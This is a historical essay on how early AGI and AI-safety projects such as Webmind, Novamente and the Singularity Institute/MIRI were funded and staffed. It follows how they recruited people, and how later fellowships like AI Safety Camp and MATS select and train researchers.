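Goertzel's first company, Webmind, set out in 1998 to build a thinking machine and sell it. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) describes how investors behaved during the boom. A co-founder's family put in the first money, enough for a few months. A Wall Street Journal column then attracted money from wealthy readers. A partner at Webmind's first venture capital firm used to call it "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because investors would have a good story to tell even if it turned out to be a swindle. In early 1999 the founders were trying to persuade venture capitalists to invest less than they wanted to.

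The money paid for an AI team of up to 45 scientists, developers and testers. But the company also needed revenue, so its staff built a program to predict financial markets from the news, another to sort messages on financial websites, and then a general system for classifying documents. The AI took longer to build than Goertzel expected. At the start of 2001 his team had a version with all the parts working together, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach.

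The dot-com crash took away both Webmind's customers and its investors. Internet companies that had wanted its software were laying off employees, and larger firms put off buying. An overseas media company that had promised to invest withdrew after eight months of negotiation. Part of a last round of funding fell through after a minor scandal about one of the investors, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. According to Timelines, the Singularity Institute started accepting donations six days later. Many people in the technology business had less to give by then.

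A crash can briefly help a project that needs volunteers, because it leaves skilled programmers without jobs. In April 2001, according to Goertzel in *Digital Intuition*, several dozen of Webmind's AI staff were working unpaid while he looked for money for a successor. By June, according to Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), about a dozen former staff were with him in a start-up that planned to sell software for analysing gene data. By the following February, the team working on Novamente, the successor to Webmind's AI, had eight members. Most people can't work unpaid for long, though some of the others may have lost faith in the project.

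### Goertzel's call for recruits

On 28 February 2002, Goertzel told the SL4 mailing list that he could use some new people for Novamente but was not very optimistic about finding any (*New Novamente team members sought*, 2002). The eight team members, most of them in Brazil, divided their time between AGI and data-mining products. "We are dreamers, but we also need to eat," he wrote. They had built about 20% of the system.

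He wanted C or C++ programmers, another mathematician, someone who had implemented programming languages, and a cognitive scientist with broad knowledge. He couldn't pay them salaries. Instead, he offered them shares in Novamente LLC, which was making no significant profit, and priority for paid jobs if funding came.

Several people had tried to join during the previous year, and one had partly succeeded. Goertzel gave three reasons why it was hard:

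1. The concepts were very difficult and unfamiliar.
2. It was hard to do this kind of work part-time, but without pay few people could afford to do it full-time.
3. The team had worked together for four years and communicated so concisely that a newcomer had trouble breaking in.

Only the second reason is directly about money, but salaries would also have helped with the other two. A full-time employee could have studied the concepts during working hours and got to know the team by working with them every day.

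Goertzel thought that someone with 5 hours a week to spare probably couldn't be useful, but that 10 to 15 hours was "probably meaningful" if the person worked efficiently. Compared with a 40-hour week, this is

10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 to 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375

of a full-time equivalent. Goertzel wanted another five to ten excellent people, who he thought might shorten the remaining work from three to five years to one or two. If he needed the equivalent of five full-time people, he would have had to find 13 to 20 volunteers.

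Each volunteer would also have needed time to learn. A recruit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, spend a couple of months reading the design documents and then complete a small trial project. With about ten months left after the reading, a volunteer would have contributed only about 0.2 to 0.3 of a year's full-time work in the first year, including the trial project.

Eight people giving 5 hours a week each would have matched the hours of one full-time programmer, but Goertzel had little use for them. His minimum came from his experience of one project, and other projects may divide into small tasks more easily. The minimum seems reasonable for a large, unfinished design, because volunteers need several hours a week just to keep up with changes, and the existing team has to answer their questions. Goertzel had also noticed that most people overestimated how much free time they would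 give, but he thought most could make a substantial amount of time if they wanted to badly enough.

### Selling products to pay for research

The Singularity Institute could have tried to support itself as Novamente did. In January 2002 a correspondent who signed as Reason asked why an AI project couldn't sell something along the way, such as consulting, a software component, a book or a newsletter. Yudkowsky replied that he had half a dozen good ideas for companies, all unrelated to AI, but that an "interim product" would soon take over the organisation. He thought a profitable product could be worse in this respect than a bad one. He also gave a good idea at most a 50% chance of success, and thought there might be no time to try again if it failed. He might have been more willing if he had still expected the Singularity in 2030.

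Novamente's later history supports his warning. Around 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented perhaps 40% of the latest design. He said they had chosen these parts largely because the company's paid projects needed them, not because they were the best foundation for AGI. But without such projects he might have had no team. The institute avoided this distraction by relying on donors, which left it vulnerable when its main donors ran out of money.

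### The end of Yudkowsky's stipend

In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer fund the institute because of "a long series of personal financial issues". The dot-com crash may well have hurt Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, but he did not mention it. The couple had been paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship of $24,000 a year and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. Yudkowsky estimated that replacing both would cost about $32,000 a year.

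Another donor had given enough for four more months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings until they ran low, then find a job that left him enough mental energy for some research. He would have considered this a failure, because he thought the work "cannot realistically be done on a part-time basis". In the same year, he and Goertzel both concluded that a project like theirs needed far more than people's spare time.

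According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American programmer earned about $60,000 in 2002. Yudkowsky's stipend was 40% of that, and the $32,000 he hoped for was a little over half. Reason's message gives another comparison. Reason reckoned that five developers could produce a commercial program in four months for a quarter of a million dollars, which comes to

$250,000 ÷ (5 × 4/12) = $150,000

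per developer per year, including office costs and other expenses as well as wages. A programmer who left an ordinary job for a post like Yudkowsky's would have given up more than half their pay for a few months' security. In any case, the institute had no second stipend to offer.

The fellowship continued. Because Yudkowsky was also a director of the institute, he had promised to use only donations given specifically for it. The institute had little money to spare. According to the filings examined in *SIAI*, it had about $32,450 at the end of 2004, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said it would cost to support one researcher for a year.

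### Thiel's money and the institute's salaries

The institute's finances improved when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began donating. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched others' donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines. In 2007 he gave $125,000, while Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. A few large donors now provided most of the income, and a single loss could still do serious damage. In 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

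In interview notes from February 2011, published by Open Philanthropy, the institute's staff roughly estimated that it was spending $500,000 a year. They said they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. They also listed what people earned:

| Person | Work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research and writing | About $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 a year |
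| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Research | $36,000 a year |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Research | $18,000 a year each, plus room and board |

*SIAI*, written by a prospective donor, says that even Yudkowsky could have earned "a fair amount more" as a software developer. The donor expected that future researchers would also have to accept less than the market rate, and suggested moving somewhere cheaper. In 2005, the institute had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which brought it closer to technology companies and wealthy donors but made a small salary harder to live on.

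In 2012 the institute advertised for people to search and summarise academic literature from home for at least 20 hours a week. It offered $14 an hour to start, and more for good work. At 40 hours a week this is $29,120 a year, less than Yudkowsky had hoped for a decade earlier. The median American programmer earned about $36 an hour in 2012 and would have taken a pay cut of about 60%. The institute did not require credentials, and the job could suit a student or someone in a country with lower living costs.

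### Larger grants after 2015

More money became available in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million among research teams. That summer MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, in what Soares (2015) called its biggest fundraiser so far.

Open Philanthropy then began to make larger grants. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to Timelines. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI totaled more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was about 15 times what the institute had spent in 2011.

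Much of the rest came from people who had made fortunes in technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has had 4,488 donors since 2000, and it names ten that have each given at least $500,000. These ten include Thiel's foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and at least four people connected with cryptocurrencies, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

The table uses figures from MIRI's tax filings, found under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* in ProPublica's charity database. Yudkowsky's 2010 pay is the approximate salary from the interview notes.

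| Year | Income | Spending | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | About $80,000 |
| 2015 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $112,040 |
| 2017 | $5.9 million | $2.1 million | $125,000 |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million | $149,829 |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | $166,490 |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $599,970 |

In 2021, MIRI received several large cryptocurrency donations, and its income was 28 times what it had been in 2010. In 2024, contributions fell to about $600,000, less than in 2010, and MIRI paid for most of its work from savings.

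By then other organisations were receiving more. METR, which tests AI models, had an income of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The Future of Life Institute's income was $21.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, though much of its work is advocacy. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million, compared with the $32,000 Yudkowsky had been looking for in 2002.

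### When people began to say that talent was the limit

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought the Singularity's supporters had plenty of talent but too little money. His view had changed by April 2003, five months after the Atkins announcement, when he told SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director. He was also planning a book on rationality to attract talented people.

By 2011 the institute was no longer asking for much more money. When Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, asked the institute's staff whether substantially more funding would let them do more, they said they had no immediate plans for it, according to notes from Open Philanthropy. They wanted a small surplus so that they could hire any great people they met. They thought a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right groundwork and team.

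In 2015, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that people choosing careers should pay more attention to gaps in talent than to gaps in funding, and the idea spread through effective altruism. MIRI's accounts seem to support him. Its income exceeded its spending by $3.8 million in 2017 and $2.0 million in 2018, so lack of money didn't keep it from hiring faster. But charities also save because donations are unpredictable, and MIRI later needed its savings. Funding for the whole field could also fall suddenly, as it did in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund, which had supported AI safety, stopped making grants.

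### Whether money and talent can be separated

How many suitable people an employer can find depends partly on what it offers them. Around 2010, Goertzel estimated the cost of a team of 33 people to build an AGI. He allowed $130,000 a year for each, including overheads, because he wanted to pay close to market rates for experienced people, many of whom would have families and homes. At that rate, the Singularity Institute's entire spending in 2010, about $645,000, would have paid for fewer than five people. Its staff could say that they needed no more money in 2011 because they were looking for people who would work for much less.

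A larger budget later helped MIRI attract staff, though this took several years. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a leading developer in the programming language Haskell. MIRI paid him $221,795 that year and $599,902 in 2021, more than three times Yudkowsky's pay at the time and almost as much as the whole institute had spent in 2010. Its total spending on salaries rose from about $1.2 million in 2017 to $4.1 million in 2020, partly because of higher pay and partly because it hired more people.

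The delay is a reason to treat money and talent as separate limits in the short term. If only a few people understand a problem well enough to work on it this year, higher salaries will mostly move them from one employer to another, and AI companies can now outbid most charities. Over a longer period, money can increase that number by paying programmers to leave their jobs and spend months reading, which is the purpose of the stipends fellowships now offer. Novamente's volunteers had to do that reading in their free time, and most of those who tried to join failed. Some of the apparent lack of talent in 2002 was therefore due to a lack of money to pay people while they learned.

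The lack of recognised talent also discouraged funders. Karnofsky told the institute in 2011 that he accepted many of its controversial views but was "a pretty long way from sold" on its team or its approach. He wanted to see impressive achievements first, such as publications or commercially successful inventions. Goertzel had the same problem raising the $25 million or so he needed for his team of 33 over five years. He had spoken to several people who could afford it and would have paid if they were confident of success, but he thought only an amazing demonstration would convince them, and he couldn't see how to build one without serious funding.

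Thiel and the other early donors gave money before anyone could show them such results. Their donations supported a few researchers, but most experienced programmers would have had to take a large pay cut to accept one of these jobs.

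## Whom the early groups were willing to accept

Some people offered to help the Singularity Institute without a salary in its first years, but the institute had little use for most of them because Yudkowsky had come to believe that only a small group of exceptionally able people could build a Friendly AI. He said so on a web page for would-be recruits, partly to discourage them.

### The refusal to open the project

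In June 1999 Yudkowsky still counted on outsiders. When a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building his AI, he replied that he first had to make sure there was "a programming community capable of coding it". After the institute was founded, he switched to a private team but kept the open plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than expected.

Adrian Tymes, who was waiting for Yudkowsky's notes in April 2001, thought secrecy was impractical. He had built complex systems and argued that nobody could build this one without first publishing notes detailed enough for somebody else to build it.

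That July, the correspondent who signed as Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers worked together on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Reason suggested that ten or twenty part-time people could work under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky answered that the institute might open up the development of its tools, but not the AI itself. He had once planned to, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer known for his essays on open source. He gave three reasons:

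1. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. The programmers who wrote Linux were making a new version of Unix, an operating system that already existed.
2. An open project struggles to get started without running code that does something "cool", and a general AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all.
3. Open source suits a loosely organised group working roughly in step, but an AI in its early stages would probably need a "very tightly knit team".

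Reason replied that a mostly finished high-level design would be enough to divide up the work. Yudkowsky thought coding a mind would be harder than Reason suggested and would demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". A part-time volunteer might write some part if it could be isolated and clearly defined, but would do so as a member of a closed project. Goertzel's Novamente was also a closed project.

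All three reasons are about how people write software. Yudkowsky did not mention any danger in publishing an AI's code, although the institute had released *Creating Friendly AI* only a month earlier. His reasons were sound engineering advice for a project with no finished design to divide up. They were weaker reasons for keeping the design work private, because Tymes was asking to read notes, not to help run the project.

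### "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer"

The institute's page for recruits, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", dates from 2002 or 2003, and Kaufman (2017) quotes several passages from it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. Yudkowsky offered people who were not geniuses some tasks that were easy to separate from the deep problems of AI. Any "decent True Hacker", meaning a really good programmer, should be able to do them. But he said there might be few such places and told readers to expect very tight competition. The main requirement was "programming ability, experience, and sustained reliable output". Some knowledge of cognitive science would help, and the team would probably program in Java.

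The standard for the core of the project was much higher. In one reader's later summary, even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Academic training counted for little. Yudkowsky was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", though he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one.

He admitted that he wrote much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", but insisted that it was true to the best of his knowledge. He wrote that the people he would eventually hire did not need to read it all, because a hint was enough for them.

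Yudkowsky still held to this standard around 2010, when a LessWrong reader asked why the institute recruited from a forum of amateurs instead of from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky answered that such people were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group made up of winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, and experienced older stars. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for evidence of talent and fast learning. The institute's later outreach to young mathematicians followed the same reasoning.

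A doctoral student in the discussion, who had met many stars at the programming olympiad, was not sure that the contest selected the right people. In the student's view, research required building up a body of work, seeing connections between theories and predicting which direction would be fruitful, and skill at small problems did not necessarily carry over. The student had also met brilliant people at Google, which had far more money and was competing for much the same recruits.

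### The argument for accepting very few people

Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 to 2008 contain an argument with three premises:

1. Building a Friendly AI takes ability that very few people have.
2. A small, close team does this kind of work better than a large one.
3. People who lack the ability can do harm.

If all of these are true, the institute was right to accept very few people.

#### Rare ability

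The evidence that Friendly AI needed rare ability was mostly Yudkowsky's own judgement of people he had met. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalls having trouble explaining to a man eager to start work on Friendly AI that the man "didn't have a hope". The man replied that if a master's degree in chemistry didn't prove someone was intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding help. Yudkowsky comments that people find it hard to distinguish between levels of ability above their own.

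One researcher Yudkowsky met at AGI conferences led a funded AGI project at a large company and turned out to be a creationist, which convinced Yudkowsky that nobody had to pass any test before starting such a project. He judged most of the others he met there to be above-average scientists, but well below leading figures in mainstream AI such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He thought McCarthy had tried to build AGI because nobody yet knew how hard it was. By 2008, he thought, someone as able as Norvig could see the difficulty and worked on something else, so AGI mostly attracted people who could not see it.

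This is a plausible account of who chose to work on AGI, but it doesn't show how much ability Friendly AI requires. Nobody had solved the problem, so there were no successful researchers to compare with the unsuccessful ones. Yudkowsky judged people's ability largely by how they talked and wrote. He believed that only someone of sufficient ability could make these judgments, so he could attribute any disagreement to the other person's lack of ability.

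One commenter on the essay argued that most innovation comes from gradual improvement, and expected AGI to grow out of services such as Google search. The commenter therefore thought that fifty people just able to earn a master's degree in chemistry would be worth far more than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. Another reader replied that the best mathematicians and programmers could easily be fifty times as productive as the weakest, but thought that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would still do better than six geniuses. If so, the institute's few exceptional people needed more ordinary colleagues.

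Another forum commenter later compared the field to physics. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics or general relativity themselves, but did useful work once others had. Yudkowsky may have been right that the foundations needed unusual people, but wrong to expect the same of everyone who followed.

#### Money and numbers

Yudkowsky (2008) made a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that neither money nor more people could yet solve Friendly AI. He believed the necessary knowledge existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory and other subjects, and no curriculum had prepared researchers to use it. He cited a rule that nobody performs outstandingly in a field without at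 least ten years of effort, and concluded that people had to start training full-time years before they were urgently needed.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for the study of Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would immediately rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant. He thought they would not be genuinely interested, since they had shown no curiosity before someone offered to pay them, and that they would produce "a mess of false solutions". He still wanted considerably more funding than there was, as multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who became interested on their own.

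This was partly right. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants drew hundreds of applications, and some of the winners did not work on smarter-than-human AI. But the fact that scientists had not worked on the subject earlier is poor evidence that they weren't interested, because a scientist who has to pay doctoral students cannot easily spend a year on a subject that nobody funds.

The ten-year rule also supports a different policy from the one on the institute's recruitment page. If training takes ten years and nobody can predict who will succeed, it makes sense to start many people early. Someone who began in 2006 would have been ready in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out.

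#### A small team

In September 2005, SL4 members argued about how large the team should be. Michael Wilson, by then the institute's second researcher, doubted that a large team would help to build an AGI. He repeated an engineer's remark that really innovative software is almost always the work of "a single mad genius". He said that AGI was very difficult to explain, and that its parts depended on each other so heavily that nobody could work on one without understanding the rest. He had tried designing an AGI with other people and found that collaboration worked only for trivial designs.

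Justin Corwin (2005), whose signature gave the web address of Peter Voss's company Adaptive A.I., could not think of any significant part of the modern world whose complex final design was one person's work. His example was Google. Although it looked like one simple idea from two students, the founders had not designed its computer clusters, its file system or the software that made its answers fast. These systems then shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin added that a person working alone makes conceptual mistakes, gets stuck and runs out of ideas.

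Wilson and Corwin disagreed less than it sounds, since Wilson accepted that the genius could have a team of programmers and Corwin didn't think the work needed a whole research centre. The history of AI since then supports Corwin, but it is weaker evidence about safety research, where a few people can still write an important paper.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a different problem in *SIAI critique*. He agreed that the breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, but expected wealthy organisations to get them by reading published work, hiring the researchers or buying the results. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than a researcher's desktop. This has largely happened. A small independent team with the best safety ideas would now have to persuade the companies that own the computers to adopt those ideas.

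#### Harm

How strict a group should be depends heavily on how much harm a poor choice can do. Suppose an applicant has a probability p of being good enough. A good applicant brings a benefit B, and a bad one does harm C. Accepting the applicant is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

If the possible harm is a tenth of the benefit, the group should accept anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being good enough. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it should require more than a 91% chance.

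Yudkowsky did not think a single weak researcher was much of a danger. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes persuading a would-be AGI builder to take Friendly AI into account. The man then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world, a reaction Yudkowsky calls a trap. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he writes that ordinary AGI researchers "are not even dangerous, as individuals", but that a large community of them can learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks that happen to work. Natural selection produced human intelligence in a similar way, by keeping lucky successes, and Yudkowsky thought such a community would have about as little control over the result.

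This is a reason not to help people build AGI, but not a reason to turn away someone of moderate ability who wants to look for flaws in a safety proposal. The institute found it hard to separate safety work from building AGI because it planned to build the AI itself, and anyone who joined would have learned how.

The premise also assumes that AGI is very dangerous unless somebody has proved it safe. Ben Goertzel called this the institute's "Scary Idea". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for it, so he reconstructed one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and then turn out badly for people. Goertzel was building an AGI and had a stake in the answer, but his complaint matters because the institute was asking applicants to accept a very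 strict standard based on this argument.

### People who stayed away

Even if all three premises were true, they would justify a small team but not a small number of applicants. A group that needs one person in 10,000 has to reach more people than a group that needs one in ten, and frightening applicants away can work only if it doesn't also deter the suitable ones.

In a call for visiting fellows around the end of 2009, Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had not contacted it because they weren't sure they were good enough. Salamon urged such people to write anyway and let the institute decide whether to reject them, since reading another application took little effort and missing a capable applicant would be a serious loss.

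Several LessWrong readers replied that the recruitment page had discouraged them or left them thinking that the institute wanted only donors and genius programmers. A Swedish software developer had worried about not being talented enough for the 2009 summer programme, but went, worked on the Singularity Summit's website and on papers, and concluded that the worry was unfounded. Yudkowsky answered that the page was for people who wanted to program the AI, not for everyone who wanted to work at the institute, and that it certainly needed updating. He also said that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar could work with a wider range of people than he could.

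The page may have put off the wrong people. According to Yudkowsky, the ablest researchers left AGI because they could see how hard it was, and others stayed because they couldn't see this. A warning about the difficulty would be most likely to discourage people who judge themselves accurately. But the institute had one or two researchers when he wrote the page. One discouraged reader conceded that Yudkowsky constantly met people who thought Friendly AI was easy, and that answering each of them took time away from the work.

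In April 2001, before the page existed, Anders Sandberg had warned against discouraging beginners. Replying to Jerry Mitchell, the novice who had asked the Extropians list how to help create a Singularity, he advised starting with Scheme, a simpler programming language than C, then moving on to Java. He joked that the Singularity would probably not arrive before Mitchell had learned to program. He considered it "very dangerous" to believe that the cutting edge was moving too fast for anyone to catch up. If that belief kept people from joining, he thought, the field might not grow enough.

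Sandberg expected the Singularity to be a worldwide change, not something "a tiny cabal in a basement" would bring about by inventing a big AI. He thought it would also need investors, philosophers, biochemists, politicians, artists and lawyers, among others. He was talking about the Singularity as a whole rather than making AI safe, but AI safety has since employed lawyers, philosophers and policy specialists as well as programmers.

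The recruitment page was still harming the institute's reputation in 2017. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, was talking to machine-learning researchers about risks from AI. Many of them did not know that anyone was trying to reduce risks from superintelligence. One who did know had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism, and gave the recruitment page as an example, saying it was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman admitted that when he first read the page, he took it for a parody of Yudkowsky.

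Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he saw the page as an old paper that science had moved beyond or as something he would retract. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like an old paper. One researcher's reaction can't show how common this view was, and that researcher also disliked Yudkowsky's more academic work. But the page had by then been online for about fourteen years, and it had stayed up long after the institute gave up its plan to hire seed AI programmers to work in Java.

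### What kind of work AI safety turned out to be

The institute, by then called MIRI, gradually became more open. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. Luke Muehlhauser said the staff were contacting technical people who might want to attend a research workshop. An outsider could now start by trying one of the problems and see from the result whether they were any good at it.

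Much of the safety research that followed was ordinary engineering and experiment. To test whether a model has a dangerous ability, for example, researchers write tasks, connect the model to the tools it needs, run it many times and check the results for errors. Nearly half of the safety papers in the 2026 study of machine-learning conferences are about interpretability or training models to behave well. About 1% are about the mathematical theory of ideal agents, the topic closest to the work Yudkowsky wanted geniuses to do.

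The claim about rare ability was wrong for most of the work that people now do. A field with hundreds of technical researchers cannot consist only of olympiad champions, and a good programmer who learns machine learning can contribute to it. The work does take skill, and today's fellowships and employers still turn many people away.

It was less clearly wrong in 2002, when there were no language models to test. Programmers could have built simulations like DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds, because small simulated worlds and algorithms that learn from rewards already existed. But somebody first had to turn the worry about badly chosen goals into experiments programmers could run, and AI researchers had no widely read list of such problems until 2016. A more welcoming page in 2002 would have brought the institute more helpers, but the institute would have had to find work for them.

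Yudkowsky still has an argument that ordinary research is not enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people will have to make AGI safe on the "first critical try", the first time a mistake would be fatal, without the simple and reliable methods that a textbook from the future would contain. He does not claim that the task is beyond human science and engineering.

He illustrates this with the functions that artificial neurons apply to their inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid function,

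σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies the signal by this slope. Leaving aside the network's other weights, ten layers shrink it to at most

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001,

or about a millionth of its original size. The function that later replaced the sigmoid in many networks is just max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so the signal passes through undiminished. It is simpler and works better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it.

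If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, thousands of competent researchers could do useful work and still fail. But researchers found the better function by experimenting and building on each other's results. A larger field in the early 2000s would have had more time to work on safety the same way, when its mistakes would have harmed nobody.

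## Fellowships and training programmes

A programmer who wants to work on AI safety today can apply for a fellowship, which offers newcomers weeks or months of paid research under a mentor. The Singularity Institute tried something similar in 2009, while its recruitment page was still putting people off. The institute gave newcomers a place to live and people to learn from, but no wages and often no particular project.

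### The house in Santa Clara

In the spring of 2009 SIAI appealed on LessWrong for volunteers and summer interns. Applicants only had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, and to have at least one of eight strengths, which ranged from "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" to getting mundane work done reliably. Interns might forecast AI progress, write papers on AI risk or test lessons in rationality. SIAI also wanted programmers, to build web applications rather than to work on its AI.

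Fifteen LessWrong users spent that summer in a house in Santa Clara, in the Bay Area. The Swedish software developer who had worried about not being talented enough went for five weeks, taking holiday from a day job. The developer's projects included The Uncertain Future, a website that let visitors assign probabilities to events and calculated what their answers implied.

The institute continued the experiment as its Visiting Fellows scheme. In a call for summer 2010, the Singularity Institute (2010) offered stays of one week to three months and paid for flights, food and lodging. Applicants emailed Anna Salamon a CV and a few sentences on why they were applying. The call sought, among others, people who could "walk into an unstructured environment and create useful projects". The scheme suited confident self-starters better than programmers who needed someone to suggest a first task.

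Fellows received no stipend. One reader of an earlier call said a month of unpaid time off work would be difficult to manage. Students could come for a summer and the Swedish developer could come during a holiday from work, but most people with rent to pay at home could not have stayed long enough to change careers.

Participants spoke highly of the programme. One 2009 intern later returned as a volunteer, mostly to write academic papers. Another wrote that they came away understanding the field of existential risk "rather than just guessing". The institute doesn't seem to have counted how many of its fellows became researchers.

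After the institute became MIRI, it relied more on workshops, where invited mathematicians and programmers spent about a week on its open problems. Nate Soares, then a Google engineer, attended one in December 2013, joined the staff the next year and was running the institute by 2015. A week let both sides see whether they suited each other but was too short to train anyone, so the workshops mainly helped people who already knew the necessary mathematics.

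### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts beginners in small teams to work on a defined project with a more experienced researcher for some weeks or months and write up the results. Its ninth edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. The organisers warned then that it might be the last because their money was running out, but the camp survived. They had also commissioned an outside evaluation, which few other programmes have done.

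Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and identified those who had first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project. It then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into safety without help. Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies.

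| Measure | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, and the camp plausibly changed their career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey: the camp was pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb trusted the second figure most and settled on 5 to 10%. The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so each additional researcher would cost between

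$60,000 ÷ (100 × 0.05) = $12,000

and

$300,000 ÷ (100 × 0.10) = $30,000.

The first sum combines the small budget with the low success rate, and the second combines the large budget with the high one. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, so the uncertainty is wider than the headline range. For comparison, Arb found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for people to train themselves in AI safety averaged $53,000 for a year.

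Arb's method is more careful than a count of successful alumni, but it still depends on Arb's judgement of who would have entered the field anyway. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and that some who began publishing afterwards may not have needed the camp. Arb also did not assess the quality of their research.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is the largest of the research fellowships. It started in late 2021 with a pilot for five people nominated by the organisers of an early online course in AI safety. Ryan Kidd, one of the five, now co-leads it. Kidd planned to expand the summer and winter cohorts of 2026 to 120 fellows each. MATS also added a third cohort a year and scheduled its first autumn programme for 28 September to 4 December 2026.

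According to MATS, its application form takes a few hours. Candidates describe their background, write two answers of 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They apply to one or more of seven tracks, which include experimental research, theory, policy and biosecurity. Candidates on the experimental track who pass the first stage then take one or two tests of research judgement and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours.

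Successful candidates next apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors may set their own tasks. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd describes the test set by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Candidates spend ten hours on a small research project, using any AI tools they like, and have to find something interesting. Kidd prefers tests like this because they resemble the job. Finally, mentors rank the candidates, candidates rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

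For the summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied, 600 reached the mentors and 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records. On the experimental track, a language model graded the applications, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

A companion page, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, adds that mathematics made up a fifth of the technical grade, which was 35% of the total. Mathematics therefore counted for 7% of the total, while machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5%. These weights fit the field's move from mathematics to experiment since Luke Muehlhauser's appeal for young mathematicians, though MATS still has a separate track for theory.

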